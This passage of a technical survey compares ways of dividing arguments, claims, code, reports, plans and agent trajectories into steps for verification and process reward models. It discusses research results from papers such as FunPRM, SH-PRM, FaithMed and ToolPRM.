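*ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, treats finding argument units and finding the relations between them as separate tasks. Checking can likewise be split into judging whether each unit is true and judging whether one unit supports another. A tree with $n$ units has $n-1$ links, each of which is an inference, so there are $2n-1$ items to check. With twenty units, a checker that judges only the units skips all nineteen inferences, out of thirty-nine items.

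A link between two units is a separate item only if there is a boundary between them. One of Stab and Gurevych's annotators often labelled a whole sentence as a claim when part of it was a premise. The support relation is then inside a single unit, so nobody has to judge it.

Links can't always be judged one at a time either. Theorists distinguish convergent premises, which each support the claim independently, from linked premises, which support it only in combination, so that if one is false, the other gives the claim no support. Stab and Gurevych leave this distinction to later analysis because it is often ambiguous in real texts. But the premises in the speed-limit argument are clearly linked. The cut in the limit gives no reason on its own to think that lives were saved, and the fall in deaths gives no reason on its own to credit the limit. A checker that tested each premise separately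 would reject both links, as it would in a sound argument with the same structure.

The same choice comes up in mathematics. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tries two ways of finding the premises of each step, so that a checker can test the step against them. The first shows a model all the earlier steps and asks which ones the new step relies on. The second asks about each earlier step separately, which takes 190 questions for a twenty-step solution and makes it harder to see when two premises support a step only together. Fact-checkers face a similar problem. Dey and Collomosse (2026) point out in *The Warrant Gap* that evidence for each part of a claim may not add up to evidence for the whole.

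### Toulmin's scheme and the premises nobody wrote down

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in 1958 that the link between evidence and claim should count as a part of the argument. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, explain his scheme with his own example. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data, or evidence, is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule linking them, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing is the law that supports this rule. A qualifier, "presumably", limits how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal gives the circumstances in which it would fail, here if both of Harry's parents were aliens.

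The warrant states the link between evidence and claim, so people can check it directly. "Does this evidence support this claim?" becomes "Are people born in Bermuda generally British subjects?", which someone can look up. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in software where people and language models work on the same argument. Claims, evidence and warrants are separate nodes in a graph, and a user can confirm, question or reject each one. In their example, a city is considering protected bike lanes because streets that have them see fewer cyclist injuries. A user can accept the injury figures and still question the warrant, that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of a crash. *WarrantScore* (2026) automates part of this for scientific peer review. A language model writes the text that would connect a reviewer's claim to the evidence, and the method evaluates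 that text to judge how well the reviewer supported the comment.

A model has to write the warrant because authors often leave it out. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of a tweet whose author doesn't want a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies some day. The unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. Someone who checked only the stated claims would find nothing false, since the author may well want children. None of the $2^{L-1}$ ways to divide the tweet isolates the premise, because the tweet doesn't state it.

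People often leave premises unstated, at least in political argument online. Pastor and Oostdijk studied 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, each labeled by five annotators. By majority vote, 29.6 percent left a premise unstated and another 4.3 percent left out the conclusion. These figures exclude uncontroversial omissions, so the true number of unstated premises must be higher. Both their detection models and an automatic discourse parser missed arguments in which the reader had to infer the link.

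Leaving a premise unstated is often harmless, because spelling out what everyone accepts would waste the reader's time. But it can also keep a weak premise from being challenged. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly didn't challenge doubtful claims that were only implied, but objected immediately when pilot versions stated the same claims openly. A step-wise checker that reads only the written claims would also miss the implied ones.

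#### Which premise should the checker add?

The obvious remedy is to write the missing premise into the argument and judge it like any other claim. *Justified or Just Convincing?* prompts the model to add skipped assumptions as separate steps and not to add new reasoning. These instructions are hard to reconcile because somebody has to decide whether an assumption the author never wrote was part of the author's reasoning.

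Pastor and Oostdijk note that adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. But that premise only restates the inference without explaining it. Their annotators therefore had to identify a familiar pattern of argument, such as argument from authority or from cause to effect, and use it to work out what was missing. The completed argument also had to entail its conclusion, which guarantees that no further premise is missing. Entailment doesn't guarantee that the author had the added premise in mind, however, and a critic who supplies a weaker premise than the author intended is attacking a straw man.

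An example in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) shows how much the added material can vary. The argument is that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odor. Asked for one missing premise, a language model wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact. Asked for six, it wrote a chain that began "Odor indicates poor waste decomposition" and continued through harmful gases, polluted air and damage to human health. The chain commits the arguer to chemistry the original never mentioned, rather than just splitting the single premise into smaller steps. A checker could refute its first link without affecting the arguer's point.

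Feng and Hunter also tested whether added premises help a program decide if one statement supports another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. The program's best accuracy was 0.426 without added premises, 0.512 with one, and 0.555 with the first four from a chain. However, they had told the language model whether each pair was a case of support or contradiction, so it wrote premises to fit a known answer. A checker doesn't know in advance whether an argument works. The result shows that added premises can supply the logic connecting two statements, but not that a model can find the right premises without knowing the answer.

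A model that fills in missing premises can also make a bad argument look sound. When a step doesn't follow from what came before, *VeriCoT* (2025) has a language model propose supporting premises from the context or from common sense, and keeps those that are consistent with what is already established. Suppose the model proposed "Nothing else affected road deaths in the city that year." This premise would make the conclusion look justified, and it would pass the consistency test because nothing in the speed-limit passage contradicts it. Someone still has to judge whether it is true.

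### Atomic claims

Fact-checkers mostly rewrite a text as a list of short claims instead of cutting it into pieces. A language model does this rewriting, called decomposition, and a checker compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia. If a sentence gets a person's profession right but their birthplace wrong, the list shows which part to fix.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties an atomic claim should have. It can't be broken into simpler claims without losing meaning, and it keeps enough of the original to avoid ambiguity. It states a fact worth verifying, rather than an opinion or common sense, and a reader can judge it without the surrounding text.

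*CREDENCE* (2026) automates some of these tests. It splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about special relativity and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". The second claim fails the test of standing alone, so a repair step replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

These rules suit encyclopedia articles better than arguments. Zhang and colleagues remove opinions and instructions before decomposing the text, and these made up 258 and 64 of the 2,907 sentences in their data. But the major claim of a persuasive essay is usually an opinion, such as that the city should add protected bike lanes. Their method would remove that claim before it could be checked, even though the rest of the essay supports it.

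Splitting can also remove reasoning. The atomicity test in *CREDENCE* checks for adverbial clauses, including those beginning with "because". If a rewriter then split "Deaths fell because the city cut its speed limit" at "because", it would leave two true claims but lose the claim that one caused the other. *PACE* (2026), which stores facts in a knowledge base to help find conflicts in users' requests, goes further and instructs its model to "avoid implications, conclusions, and consequences". That is sensible for storing background facts, but a checker who used the same instruction would miss conclusions such as the claim that the new limit saved ten lives.

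#### Molecular facts

Even for plain facts, two of the properties conflict, because a smaller claim keeps less context and is less likely to make sense alone. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim can be "too atomic". Their example is a passage stating that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the claim identifies her only by name, a checker may find evidence about another Ann Jansson and mark the claim as supported.

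Adding every known detail doesn't solve the problem. If the claim also gives her date of birth and her club, a source has to confirm those too, and most articles about the medal won't mention them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose a compromise that they call a molecular fact. It must mean the same thing alone as the original claim meant in its context. Among the rewrites $\mathcal{M}$ that meet this condition, the best one is

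$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$. In other words, the claim should identify its subject by a detail that most sources would mention, such as "the Swedish footballer". Nobody can count all those documents, so in practice a language model decides whether several people share the name, picks a distinguishing feature such as profession or location, and rewrites the claim to include it.

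Gunjal and Durrett tested two simpler rewriting prompts to find out how often too much context does harm. One turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that also described the album as a compilation. If an article gives the year but doesn't call the album a compilation, a checker would reject the rewritten claim as unsupported even though the date is right. This fault affected 1.7 percent of claims with the more cautious prompt and 9.6 percent with the other.

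They then compared 25 rewrites from each method by hand. The molecular method included the right amount of context in 52 percent of its rewrites, against 24 percent for the cautious prompt, which usually left the claim ambiguous, and 16 percent for the other, which usually added too much. The improvement is clear, though the sample is small, and about half of the molecular facts still had too much context or too little.

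A molecular fact restores context about who, where and when, but not the reasons the author gave. For example, "The city's 2022 speed limit saved ten lives" is a good molecular fact, but it omits the bad inference that led to it.

#### How many atomic claims does a text contain?

Different methods of splitting the same text into atomic claims can find very different numbers of them, which suggests that the claims are not really indivisible. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on biographies of 500 people written by each of twelve language models. A prompt from one earlier project produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography, a prompt from another produced 32.9, and Wanner and colleagues' own method produced 43.5. A version of GPT-3.5 that is now old did most of this work, but the differences came from the methods, since the biographies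 and the model were the same.

The original sentences supported almost all the claims in the longer lists, an average of 42.3 out of 43.5. The lists differed in length because each method stopped dividing the sentences at a different point, which the worked examples in the prompt seem to have determined. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced almost the same average number of claims, 32.6 and 32.9.

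Wanner and colleagues wrote their examples to follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. The resulting facts could still be divided further. For example, one sentence said that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, and that his films "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers alike". No method divided the date into day, month and year, or listed all four combinations of the two verbs with the two groups of people.

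Wanner and colleagues prefer methods that produce more supported claims, because smaller claims make errors easier to locate precisely. But that count also rises when a method repeats itself, and they observed that some methods list a fact and then list it again with one detail added. "Atomic" therefore describes where a particular method stops splitting the text, and two checkers who both say they judge atomic claims may be judging very different steps. The choice of method also changed the share of claims that counted as supported for the same biographies.

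### The speed-limit argument in three divisions

The table shows what a checker would receive if it divided the speed-limit argument by sentence, by argument unit or by atomic claim.

| Division | Items to judge | Must anyone judge the causal leap? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The three sentences as written | Only if the checker tests the third against its prefix |
| Argument units | Two premises, one claim, and the link from the premises to the claim | Yes, because the link is an item |
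| Atomic claims | The city cut its limit in 2022; road deaths fell from 50 to 40; road deaths fell by 25 percent; the 2022 limit saved ten lives | No, the last item is only a fact to look up |

The argument units are almost the same as the sentences. The main difference is that "So" is separated from the last sentence and treated as a link that someone must accept or reject. For this argument, recording that link matters more than changing where the units begin and end.

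Atomic claims are the smallest items in the table, and they do worst. As when checking one sentence at a time, the checker doesn't have to ask whether the fall in deaths was good evidence for the claim about the ten lives. Splitting the sentence into claims also makes the arithmetic error harder to find. The original sentence puts the figures 50 and 40 next to the 25 percent they contradict, but a checker who reads the percentage as a separate claim has to look up the figures again.

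Adding Toulmin's warrant puts the link between evidence and conclusion into a sentence, but the checker's verdict then depends on which warrant is added. "If deaths fall after a city lowers its speed limit, the lower limit caused the whole fall" would justify the conclusion but is plainly false. "Lower speed limits tend to reduce deaths" is much more plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that the new limit may have saved some lives, not the figure of ten.

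## Using the parts that code and long documents already have

The third view is that a step should be a part the work already has, such as a line, statement or function in a program, or a section in a long report. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) presents a training method tested on web-interface code and mathematics. The method uses the same algorithm for every task, but the paper argues that the reward for each step "must be defined against the structure of the task".

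Few people have done this for code yet. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) looked for openly available reward models for code in September 2026 and found that most score only finished programs. It found two that score steps, but neither met its requirements, so it used a mathematics reward model on Python programs instead.

### Lines, statements, functions and test runs

A short Python function shows what each kind of step lets a checker see:

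```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

A checker that evaluates one line at a time processes `total = 0` before the loop that follows, so it can't yet determine whether 0 is the right starting value. Checking by line locates a mistake precisely, but a long program has hundreds of lines.

A statement is a complete instruction. It often fits on one line, but a `for` statement includes everything indented under it. A checker that judges statements therefore gets the whole loop at once and can see that it adds up the numbers.

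A function has inputs and an output, so a checker can run it as well as read it. For example, a function called `average` should return 3 for the list 2 and 4, but it crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The function lacks a line to handle the empty list, though no single line is wrong, since the division works for every other list.

The largest unit is a round in which the model edits the whole program and runs it. In *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024), each step holds the model's reasoning, a version of the program and a score. A checker can then see whether all the parts work together, but a failed test doesn't show which part to fix.

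### Labelling lines by changing them

Labelling lines of code by hand is expensive, so *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels them automatically. The method starts with correct solutions to short Python exercises and counts every line as a positive example. A second model then rewrites one line at a time, either to change what it does or to do the same thing differently. The new line is positive if the program still passes all its tests with that line in place, and negative otherwise. For example, changing `total = 0` to `total = 1` would produce a negative example, and changing `total = total + n` to the equivalent `total += n` a positive one.

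These labels depend on good tests. Some faulty lines passed the original tests, so Ye and colleagues had a model write more.

The labels also depend on the rest of the program, but the reward model's input stops at the line it is judging. Starting the total at 1 is a mistake in this program, but it would be fine if a later line subtracted 1. A negative label therefore means that the line doesn't fit one particular ending, even if another ending would make the program correct. Ye and colleagues describe a method from the same period, by Dai and others, that avoids this problem by having a model complete the program from each point and testing the completed programs.

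On new examples, the reward model correctly classified 84 percent of the positive lines but only 65 percent of the negative ones. Ye and colleagues still used it to train a small code model by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each line. On 100 test problems, with one attempt at each, the code model solved 18.0 percent before this training and 18.7 percent after it. Training with an outcome reward model built from the same data instead raised the score to 20.1 percent. With 80 attempts per problem, the scores were 60.3, 63.8 and 57.9 percent, in the same order.

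The second comparison overstates the line-level method's advantage because this outcome model was unusually weak over many attempts. Three other outcome-based methods solved between 61.0 and 62.0 percent, and the line-level method beat the best of them by about two problems. Its lead was larger on the problems with the longest solutions, where it solved 59.6 percent against 53.4 for the best outcome method. One would expect step scores to help most on these problems, but they were only part of a small test set.

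Feedback on a line of code can extend to the lines around it. *BoT-GRPO* uses static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, to find lines with errors. The effect of each error on the reward then fades with distance from that line. This makes sense because the cause of an error is often a few lines away from where a tool detects it.

### Prompting a model to write functions

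In *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the steps are functions. Models often write a short program as one block, so the method first prompts the model to put separate pieces of logic into separate functions. The main function comes first, followed by its helpers, and each function begins with a docstring, a short description of what it does. In one example, the program finds the median of two sorted lists. The main function searches for the right place to split the lists, one helper finds the values on either side of a split, and another checks whether the split is correct.

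Writing the main function before its helpers creates the same difficulty as opening an essay with its conclusion. When the reward model scores the main function, the helpers don't exist yet, so the score can reflect only whether the plan would work if the helpers were written correctly.

Like StepWiser, FunPRM labels a partial solution by the share of sampled completions that succeed. These estimates are noisy, but tests give reliable labels for finished programs, and Zhang and colleagues use the reliable labels to correct the noisy ones. They add an adjustable correction to each noisy label, train the reward model briefly on the corrected labels, and then measure how well it scores finished programs:

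$$w'(c) = w - \eta\,\nabla_w E_{\text{partial}}(w,\ q + c), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_c\ E_{\text{finished}}\big(w'(c),\ t\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $q$ for the noisy labels, $c$ for the corrections and $t$ for the test results of the finished programs. $E_{\text{partial}}$ and $E_{\text{finished}}$ measure the model's error on partial and finished programs. The first expression is one training update of size $\eta$, and the second gives the corrections that make the updated model best at scoring finished programs. A corrected label therefore helps predict whether the whole program works, which is not quite the same as rating the function itself.

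FunPRM chooses among eight candidate programs by averaging the scores of each program's steps. A mistake in the last of four functions might produce the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.7. If the same program were a single function, its only score would be 0.1. Averaging can hide a late mistake, especially in a program with many functions.

The main test used 131 recent competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench and candidates written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

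| Method of choosing a program | Solved (percent) | Problems out of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 77.1 | 101 |
| Line-level process reward model (Skywork-PRM) | 78.1 | about 102 |
| Outcome reward model | 79.4 | 104 |
| FunPRM without functions | 80.1 | 105 |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2 | 105 |
| FunPRM | 80.9 | 106 |

FunPRM solved the most problems, but only two more than the outcome model and about four more than the line-level model. The fourth row is the best test of using functions as steps, because FunPRM becomes an outcome reward model without them. With the functions removed, FunPRM solved one fewer problem, a difference that could easily be chance.

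A larger test supports the same conclusion more strongly. On 454 problems, with candidates from four other models, FunPRM beat the outcome model by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points and the line-level model by 0.4 to 2.4. Because the lead held across all four models, it is less likely to be due to luck. However, the larger test didn't include a version of FunPRM without functions. The line-level model also came from another team and was trained on different data, so its lower scores don't show that lines are worse steps than functions.

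Other evidence suggests that the steps used to train a reward model don't have to match the work it scores. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one reward model trained on mathematics and another trained on code to choose among eight programs. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the mathematics reward model did better on three of four test sets, including LiveCodeBench, where it scored 22.6 percent against the code reward model's 18.7. Perhaps both had mostly learned to recognise when a solution is going well, which doesn't require recognising a correct line or function.

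### Testing each function on its own

FunPRM's reward model reads functions but doesn't run them. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) label functions by running tests on them. They have a model rewrite a correct solution as several functions and write tests for each. They then delete the code inside the functions, keeping the names, inputs and descriptions, and have the model they are training fill it in again. To label a new function, they put it into the correct program in place of the original and run its tests. Training makes the model more likely to write functions that pass and less likely to write functions that fail. The whole program also gets an outcome label.

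One experiment tested whether failing functions cause a program to fail. In programs where some functions passed and others failed, replacing the failing functions with correct versions repaired 74.9 percent of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9 percent, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2 percent. The pass/fail labels therefore locate faults well, and they have a clearer meaning than a score for how likely a partial program is to succeed.

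Running the functions was essential. When Nechnech and colleagues asked a language model to predict the test results instead, its predictions were right for 94.1 percent of failing functions but only 52.2 percent of passing ones, so it labeled about half of the correct functions as faulty. Training on these predictions led to worse performance on the harder test sets than training on the real test results, even though the steps were the same.

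Function labels were most useful where they disagreed with the outcome. One task-scheduling program passed every whole-program test, although one of its functions gave too low an answer when there were many tasks. Outcome supervision would have rewarded that function. On LiveCodeBench, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 11.6 percent after outcome training and 12.7 percent after training with function labels as well. Leaving out the labels that conflicted with the outcome cut the gain to 0.3 points. The outcome label still mattered, since training on function labels alone gave 11.2 percent.

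### Faults that no single function contains

Suppose one function returns a distance in kilometres and another expects it in miles. Each does what its description says and passes its own tests, but the program gives wrong answers. A programmer could fix it by changing either function or by converting the distance before passing it on, so the error doesn't belong to either function alone.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in code written by language models, found that faults like this, in how components interact, were more common in harder problems. Another example is passing a value of the wrong type to a function. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, catches many type errors, but it wouldn't catch the mistake with miles because both distances are just numbers. Models aren't reliable at finding such faults either. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026)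 tested models on reused code that didn't fit its new surroundings, for example because it returned something the rest of the program didn't expect. In nearly 60 percent of cases, the models overlooked the problem and copied the code.

Nechnech and colleagues' method can miss these faults because it tests each function surrounded by correct code. They also ran the tests inside the model's own program. The two results agreed for 89.4 percent of 43,458 functions. For the rest, whether the function passed depended on the code around it.

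The problem resembles the one in arguments, where a checker can approve every claim and still miss a bad inference. But links are easier to find in code than in prose, because a function has to call another by name to use it. A checker could list all the calls in a program and judge each one separately. Neither FunPRM nor Nechnech and colleagues' method does this. FunPRM's reward model might still detect a mismatch, since its input includes all the earlier functions along with the current one.

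### Rewarding a report section by section

A section of a report can't be run, so someone has to decide what makes it good. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each section from 0 to 5 on adherence (it keeps to its title), coherence (it is logical and follows naturally from the text before it) and relevance (it helps answer the user's question). The reward is the average of the three scores. These sections, which the paper calls paragraphs, come from an outline and average about 1,480 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words.

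The method, SH-PRM, has the model write one section at a time from the question, the outline and the earlier sections. During training, the model writes eight versions of the same section. The advantage of version $i$ of section $k$, which determines how far training makes that version more or less likely, is

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the version's reward, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, a version that scores 4 has an advantage of about 1. All eight versions follow the same earlier text, so the comparison isolates the quality of this section.

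With a single reward for the whole report, every section gets the same advantage, so a good third section in a poor report counts as poor. Xu and colleagues write the signal that section $t$ receives as $r_t + R_{-t}$, where $R_{-t}$ is the sum of the other sections' rewards. As the report gets longer, more of that signal comes from the other sections.

On DeepResearch Bench, which tests research reports, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 29.49 out of 100 before training, 33.42 after training with whole-document rewards and 35.61 after training with SH-PRM. The researchers also trained a version that scored each section by the same three criteria but combined the scores into one reward for the document. It reached 34.16, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from crediting each section separately.

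But SH-PRM also judges in more detail, giving each section three scores, while the whole-document method gives a single overall score. With one overall score per section, Qwen3-8B reached 34.55, about halfway between the two methods. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 36.03 with whole-document rewards, 36.48 with one score per section and 38.84 with three. For the larger model, dividing the report into sections added 0.45 points, and the more detailed criteria added another 2.36.

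Gemini also served as the judge in the evaluation, so the models may have learned its preferences. A second language model ranked the methods in the same order. Human readers preferred SH-PRM's reports to those from whole-document training in 56 percent of comparisons. The paper also gives average ranks of 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72 for its three systems. These can't all be right, because they add up to 6.97 and the average ranks of three systems ranked first to third must add up to 6. The win rates in the paper imply ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which would put the systems much closer together.

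#### How many sections?

Xu and colleagues varied the number of segments with Qwen3-8B.

| Segments | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 64.3 |

Scores rose as the number of segments increased to six, then fell. The researchers conclude that large segments make the reward too sparse, while small ones harm the document's coherence. That is plausible, but the outlines in their training data had three to six sections, so eight and ten segments may have scored worse because they were unfamiliar to the model.

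The table's numbers also don't match the main results for the same model, which were 35.61 on DeepResearch Bench and 70.6 on WritingBench. The table's best row is higher on the first benchmark and lower on the second, so the two experiments probably used different settings. The table is evidence that the number of segments matters, but it doesn't establish that six is the right number for reports in general.

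### The price of writing in checkable parts

FunPRM prompts the model to write functions, and SH-PRM asks it to write one section at a time, so that the output has steps. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, also divide the output into steps, for models that write tests to expose bugs. Their template has the model analyse the bug, design an input and then predict the correct output, and each stage is a step.

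*R2-Write* (2026) instead lets the model think freely before it writes. A second model then searches that thinking for passages that identify a problem and propose a solution, and only those passages receive a process score. This constrains the writing model less, but the steps depend on what the second model finds.

Some outputs already come in parts. *SD-GRPO* (2026) trains models on tasks such as captioning an image with several panels, where each panel has its own reference caption. Most outputs have to be reworked before they divide this way. Nechnech and colleagues began with 25,443 programming problems from one collection and kept the 5,832 that asked for a function. Of these, only 2,559 (43.9 percent) had a solution that still passed its tests after a model had rewritten it as several functions. Their method could therefore use about a tenth of the collection, and none of the problems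 rated hard or very hard. FunPRM has a milder form of the same problem. Some of o4-mini's solutions to hard problems contained a single function, which leaves a function-level checker with only one step to judge.

Writing in parts could also make the work itself worse. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, tested this with the example programs that people put in a prompt. They set the ideal number of functions at one for every five independent paths through the code. They then had a model divide programs into functions, and had programmers undo the division by hand so that nothing else would differ. The divided examples led to slightly better code on one set of problems, but on the other, the undivided ones did better for four of five models. *MoTCoder* (2023), which trains models to write in modules, found that finer division helped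 on complex problems. These results come from older models and don't agree, but they give little reason to expect a large loss. People may even prefer code written in parts. Three computer science researchers found FunPRM's code easier to read and fix than ordinary output.

A more serious problem is that nobody checks the division into parts. Nechnech and colleagues take the list of functions from a correct solution, so the model never chooses it. In SH-PRM, the outline is part of the input. The earlier sections that the model sees in training are reference text rather than its own work, so it gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes. Training also doesn't reward a section for setting up later ones.

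Suppose an outline for a report on the speed limit has sections on the new law, the fall in deaths and the lives saved, but none on other possible causes of the fall. Every section could score well on adherence, coherence and relevance. A section that discussed traffic levels or safer cars might lose points for straying from its title.

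## Actions in plans and turns in conversations

Plans and conversations also seem to come already divided into steps, namely actions and turns, but a checker could judge larger or smaller parts just as sensibly. Booking a room may be one action in a plan but a dozen clicks on a website. A single turn can apologise for a delay, answer one question and ask another.

### Validating a plan

Automated planning, a field much older than language models, has an exact definition of a valid step. It describes the world as a set of facts. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it. It also has effects, which are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. In a state $s$, the action is valid if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

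$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

To validate a plan, a program tests the first action's preconditions against the initial state, applies the action's effects and repeats this for each later action, using the updated state. It then checks that the final state contains every fact in the goal. A plan with $n$ actions therefore needs $n+1$ checks, one for each action and one for the goal.

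Suppose an AI agent plans a workshop on a budget of €1,000. It books a room for €450, rents a projector for €250 and orders lunch for €380. The room is available that day, and the other two actions require only that the workshop has a room. Each action is valid, but together they cost €1,080, which is €80 over budget.

If the budget is part of the goal, the final check fails without locating the problem. The designer could instead give each purchase the precondition that enough money remains. The checker then rejects the lunch, because only €300 is left when the agent orders it. If the agent had ordered lunch before renting the projector, the checker would have rejected the projector instead. The checker accepts the room in both cases, even though a cheaper room would fix the plan.

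Suppose lunch costs only €280, so the plan stays within budget, but the agent never invites anyone. Every action is valid and affordable, and every prefix could begin a successful plan. The agent's only mistake was to stop, so dividing the plan into its actions gives no step that contains the mistake. A checker can still record it against a step if the designer treats finishing as an action, with the precondition that the agent has met the goal.

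### One plan, several correct segmentations

Hierarchical planning starts from tasks instead of actions. The planner breaks each task into smaller tasks until only actions remain, which gives the plan the shape of a tree. Holding the workshop might break into three tasks with two actions each:

- find a venue (look for free rooms, book one)
- arrange lunch (choose a menu, order it)
- invite guests (write the invitation, send it)

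A checker can judge the whole plan as one step. Or it can go down a level and treat each of the three tasks either as one step or as two, which gives $2^3 = 8$ more segmentations. In general, a task $v$ with subtasks $c$ has

$$N(v) = 1 + \prod_{c} N(c)$$

segmentations that follow the tree, where $N = 1$ for a single action. Six actions in a row can be divided in 32 ways, and nine of those fit this tree. All nine are correct, but they are useful for different things. A checker that judges tasks can ask whether the venue took too much of the budget, while one that judges actions can ask whether the agent booked the room it had picked.

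An agent's log usually lists only the actions, so someone has to reconstruct the tree. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) builds larger units from records of coding agents. Its method finds actions that often occur next to each other, such as editing a file and running a test, and merges them into one procedure, the same way many developers build tokens out of letters. Larger units make sense for such records because a single action can reveal very little. For one agent based on Claude 4, 60 percent of all transitions were from reading one file to reading another.

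Oderinwale stopped at a vocabulary of 192 procedures, where a measure of clustering quality peaked. The method was meant to compare agents by their habits. In 85.7 percent of cases, it correctly identified which agent had produced an unseen trajectory. Frequency is a good guide to habits, but less so to purpose, because two actions that an agent often takes in a row become one unit whether or not they serve the same task.

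### Thought, action and observation

Most agents built on language models work in a cycle. The model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and receives the result, which researchers call an observation. A step in an agent's trajectory usually includes all three. This is convenient, but when steps are scored, sound reasoning followed by a careless action gets a single score. The step also includes the observation, which the agent didn't produce.

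In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) handle this by judging each step only on the parts that apply to it. Their agent answers medical questions. At each step it writes its reasoning, then either searches for evidence or gives its final answer. The judge, a language model, reads that reasoning and action together with the evidence from the previous search. An observation therefore counts as material for the next step, where the agent has to respond to it.

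The judge uses a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. A medical expert edited the final list, which covers five stages of evidence-based medicine.

| When the step | The judge checks whether the agent |
|---|---|
| is the first | asks a clear clinical question |
| ends in a search | looks for relevant evidence |
| follows a search that found something | assesses that evidence and applies it to the patient |
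| gives the final answer | reviews its reasoning and decision |

A step can fall into several rows. If the agent reads results and then searches again, the judge checks both how the agent used those results and what it is looking for next.

In training, FaithMed compares each step with steps that other attempts took in a similar situation. The signal for step $k$ of attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{P}$$

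where $A_i^O$ depends on whether the final answer was correct, $A_{i,k}^P$ on how well the step met its checklist, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Across seven medical benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 percent after training on final answers alone and 47.8 percent with the step scores added. A 4-billion model went from 56.5 to 61.2 percent.

Most of this gain seems to come from assigning the scores to the right steps. When the researchers gave the checklist score to the whole attempt instead, the two models reached only 41.5 and 56.8 percent. An early search then gets credit or blame for later steps, as it does with a single reward for a whole report. On one of the seven benchmarks, though, the larger model did better with final answers alone, scoring 66.1 percent compared with 63.5 percent with step scores. The step scores also added only 1.1 and 2.1 points over final answers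 when the models had first learned from a stronger model's worked examples.

#### Inside a single action

An action can also contain several decisions. To order lunch, an agent might call `order_lunch(people=40, date="12 May")`, which requires it to choose the function, the number of people and the date. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these choices as a step. It labels the function name and each argument with its value. Further labels record whether the arguments are complete, whether the call is correct and whether the whole response is correct. The completeness label provides a place to record a missing argument, just as a finishing action does for a missing invitation.

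Lin and colleagues trained three reward models on the same data with different sets of labels, then tested how often each one correctly judged a whole response.

| Labels used in training | Correct judgements (percent) | Mistakes in 66,049 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response only | 98.39 | about 1,060 |
| All labels except those for arguments | 99.06 | about 620 |
| All labels | 99.38 | about 410 |

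This test isolates the effect of granularity better than most, because the three models differ only in their labels. Finer labels removed more than half of the mistakes. But function calls are easy to label, because the researchers could compare each part with a known correct call. Few tasks outside software have a known correct answer for every part.

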